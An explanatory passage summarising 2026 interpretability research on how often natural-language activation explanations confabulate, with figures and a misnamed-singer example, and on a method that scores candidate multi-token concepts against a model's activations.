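Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims they checked. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The activation's description correctly said that the text was giving someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

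The descriptions still contained specific information. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that gave different answers to the same question, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". With NLAs that Lek and colleagues had trained, a language model typically gave the right answer about 3 to 11 times as much probability after reading the matching description as after reading the description of the other text. A different training objective reduced the share of unsupported claims to 61–73%, which is still too high to trust a name that appears only once.

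Another recent method lets researchers test directly whether an activation matches a particular name. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) start with the tokens an activation seems likely to make the model produce, such as "black", and have the model complete them into candidates such as "black hole". They then prompt the model to keep each candidate in mind, using fixed wording, and record its activations over an unrelated sentence that follows. Subtracting the usual activations for that sentence leaves a vector for the candidate, which they compare with the original activation.

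The researchers tested this on 2,400 sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it, using five models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The better of two versions ranked the right concept among the top ten for 54.5% of the sentences. When the researchers added the right concept to the list of candidates, both versions together succeeded in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model. Most failures therefore happened because the right concept was missing from the list.

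A researcher can use the method to test specific candidates, even if no dictionary has a feature for them. To find out whether an activation represents Rosalind Franklin, one could compare the scores for Franklin, Watson and Crick. The method still assumes that each concept has a direction, and the success rates are generous because a concept counted as found if it reached the top ten in any one of several middle layers. But replacing one concept's vector with another's changed the models' answers as expected, so the vectors affect the models' output as well as matching a description.
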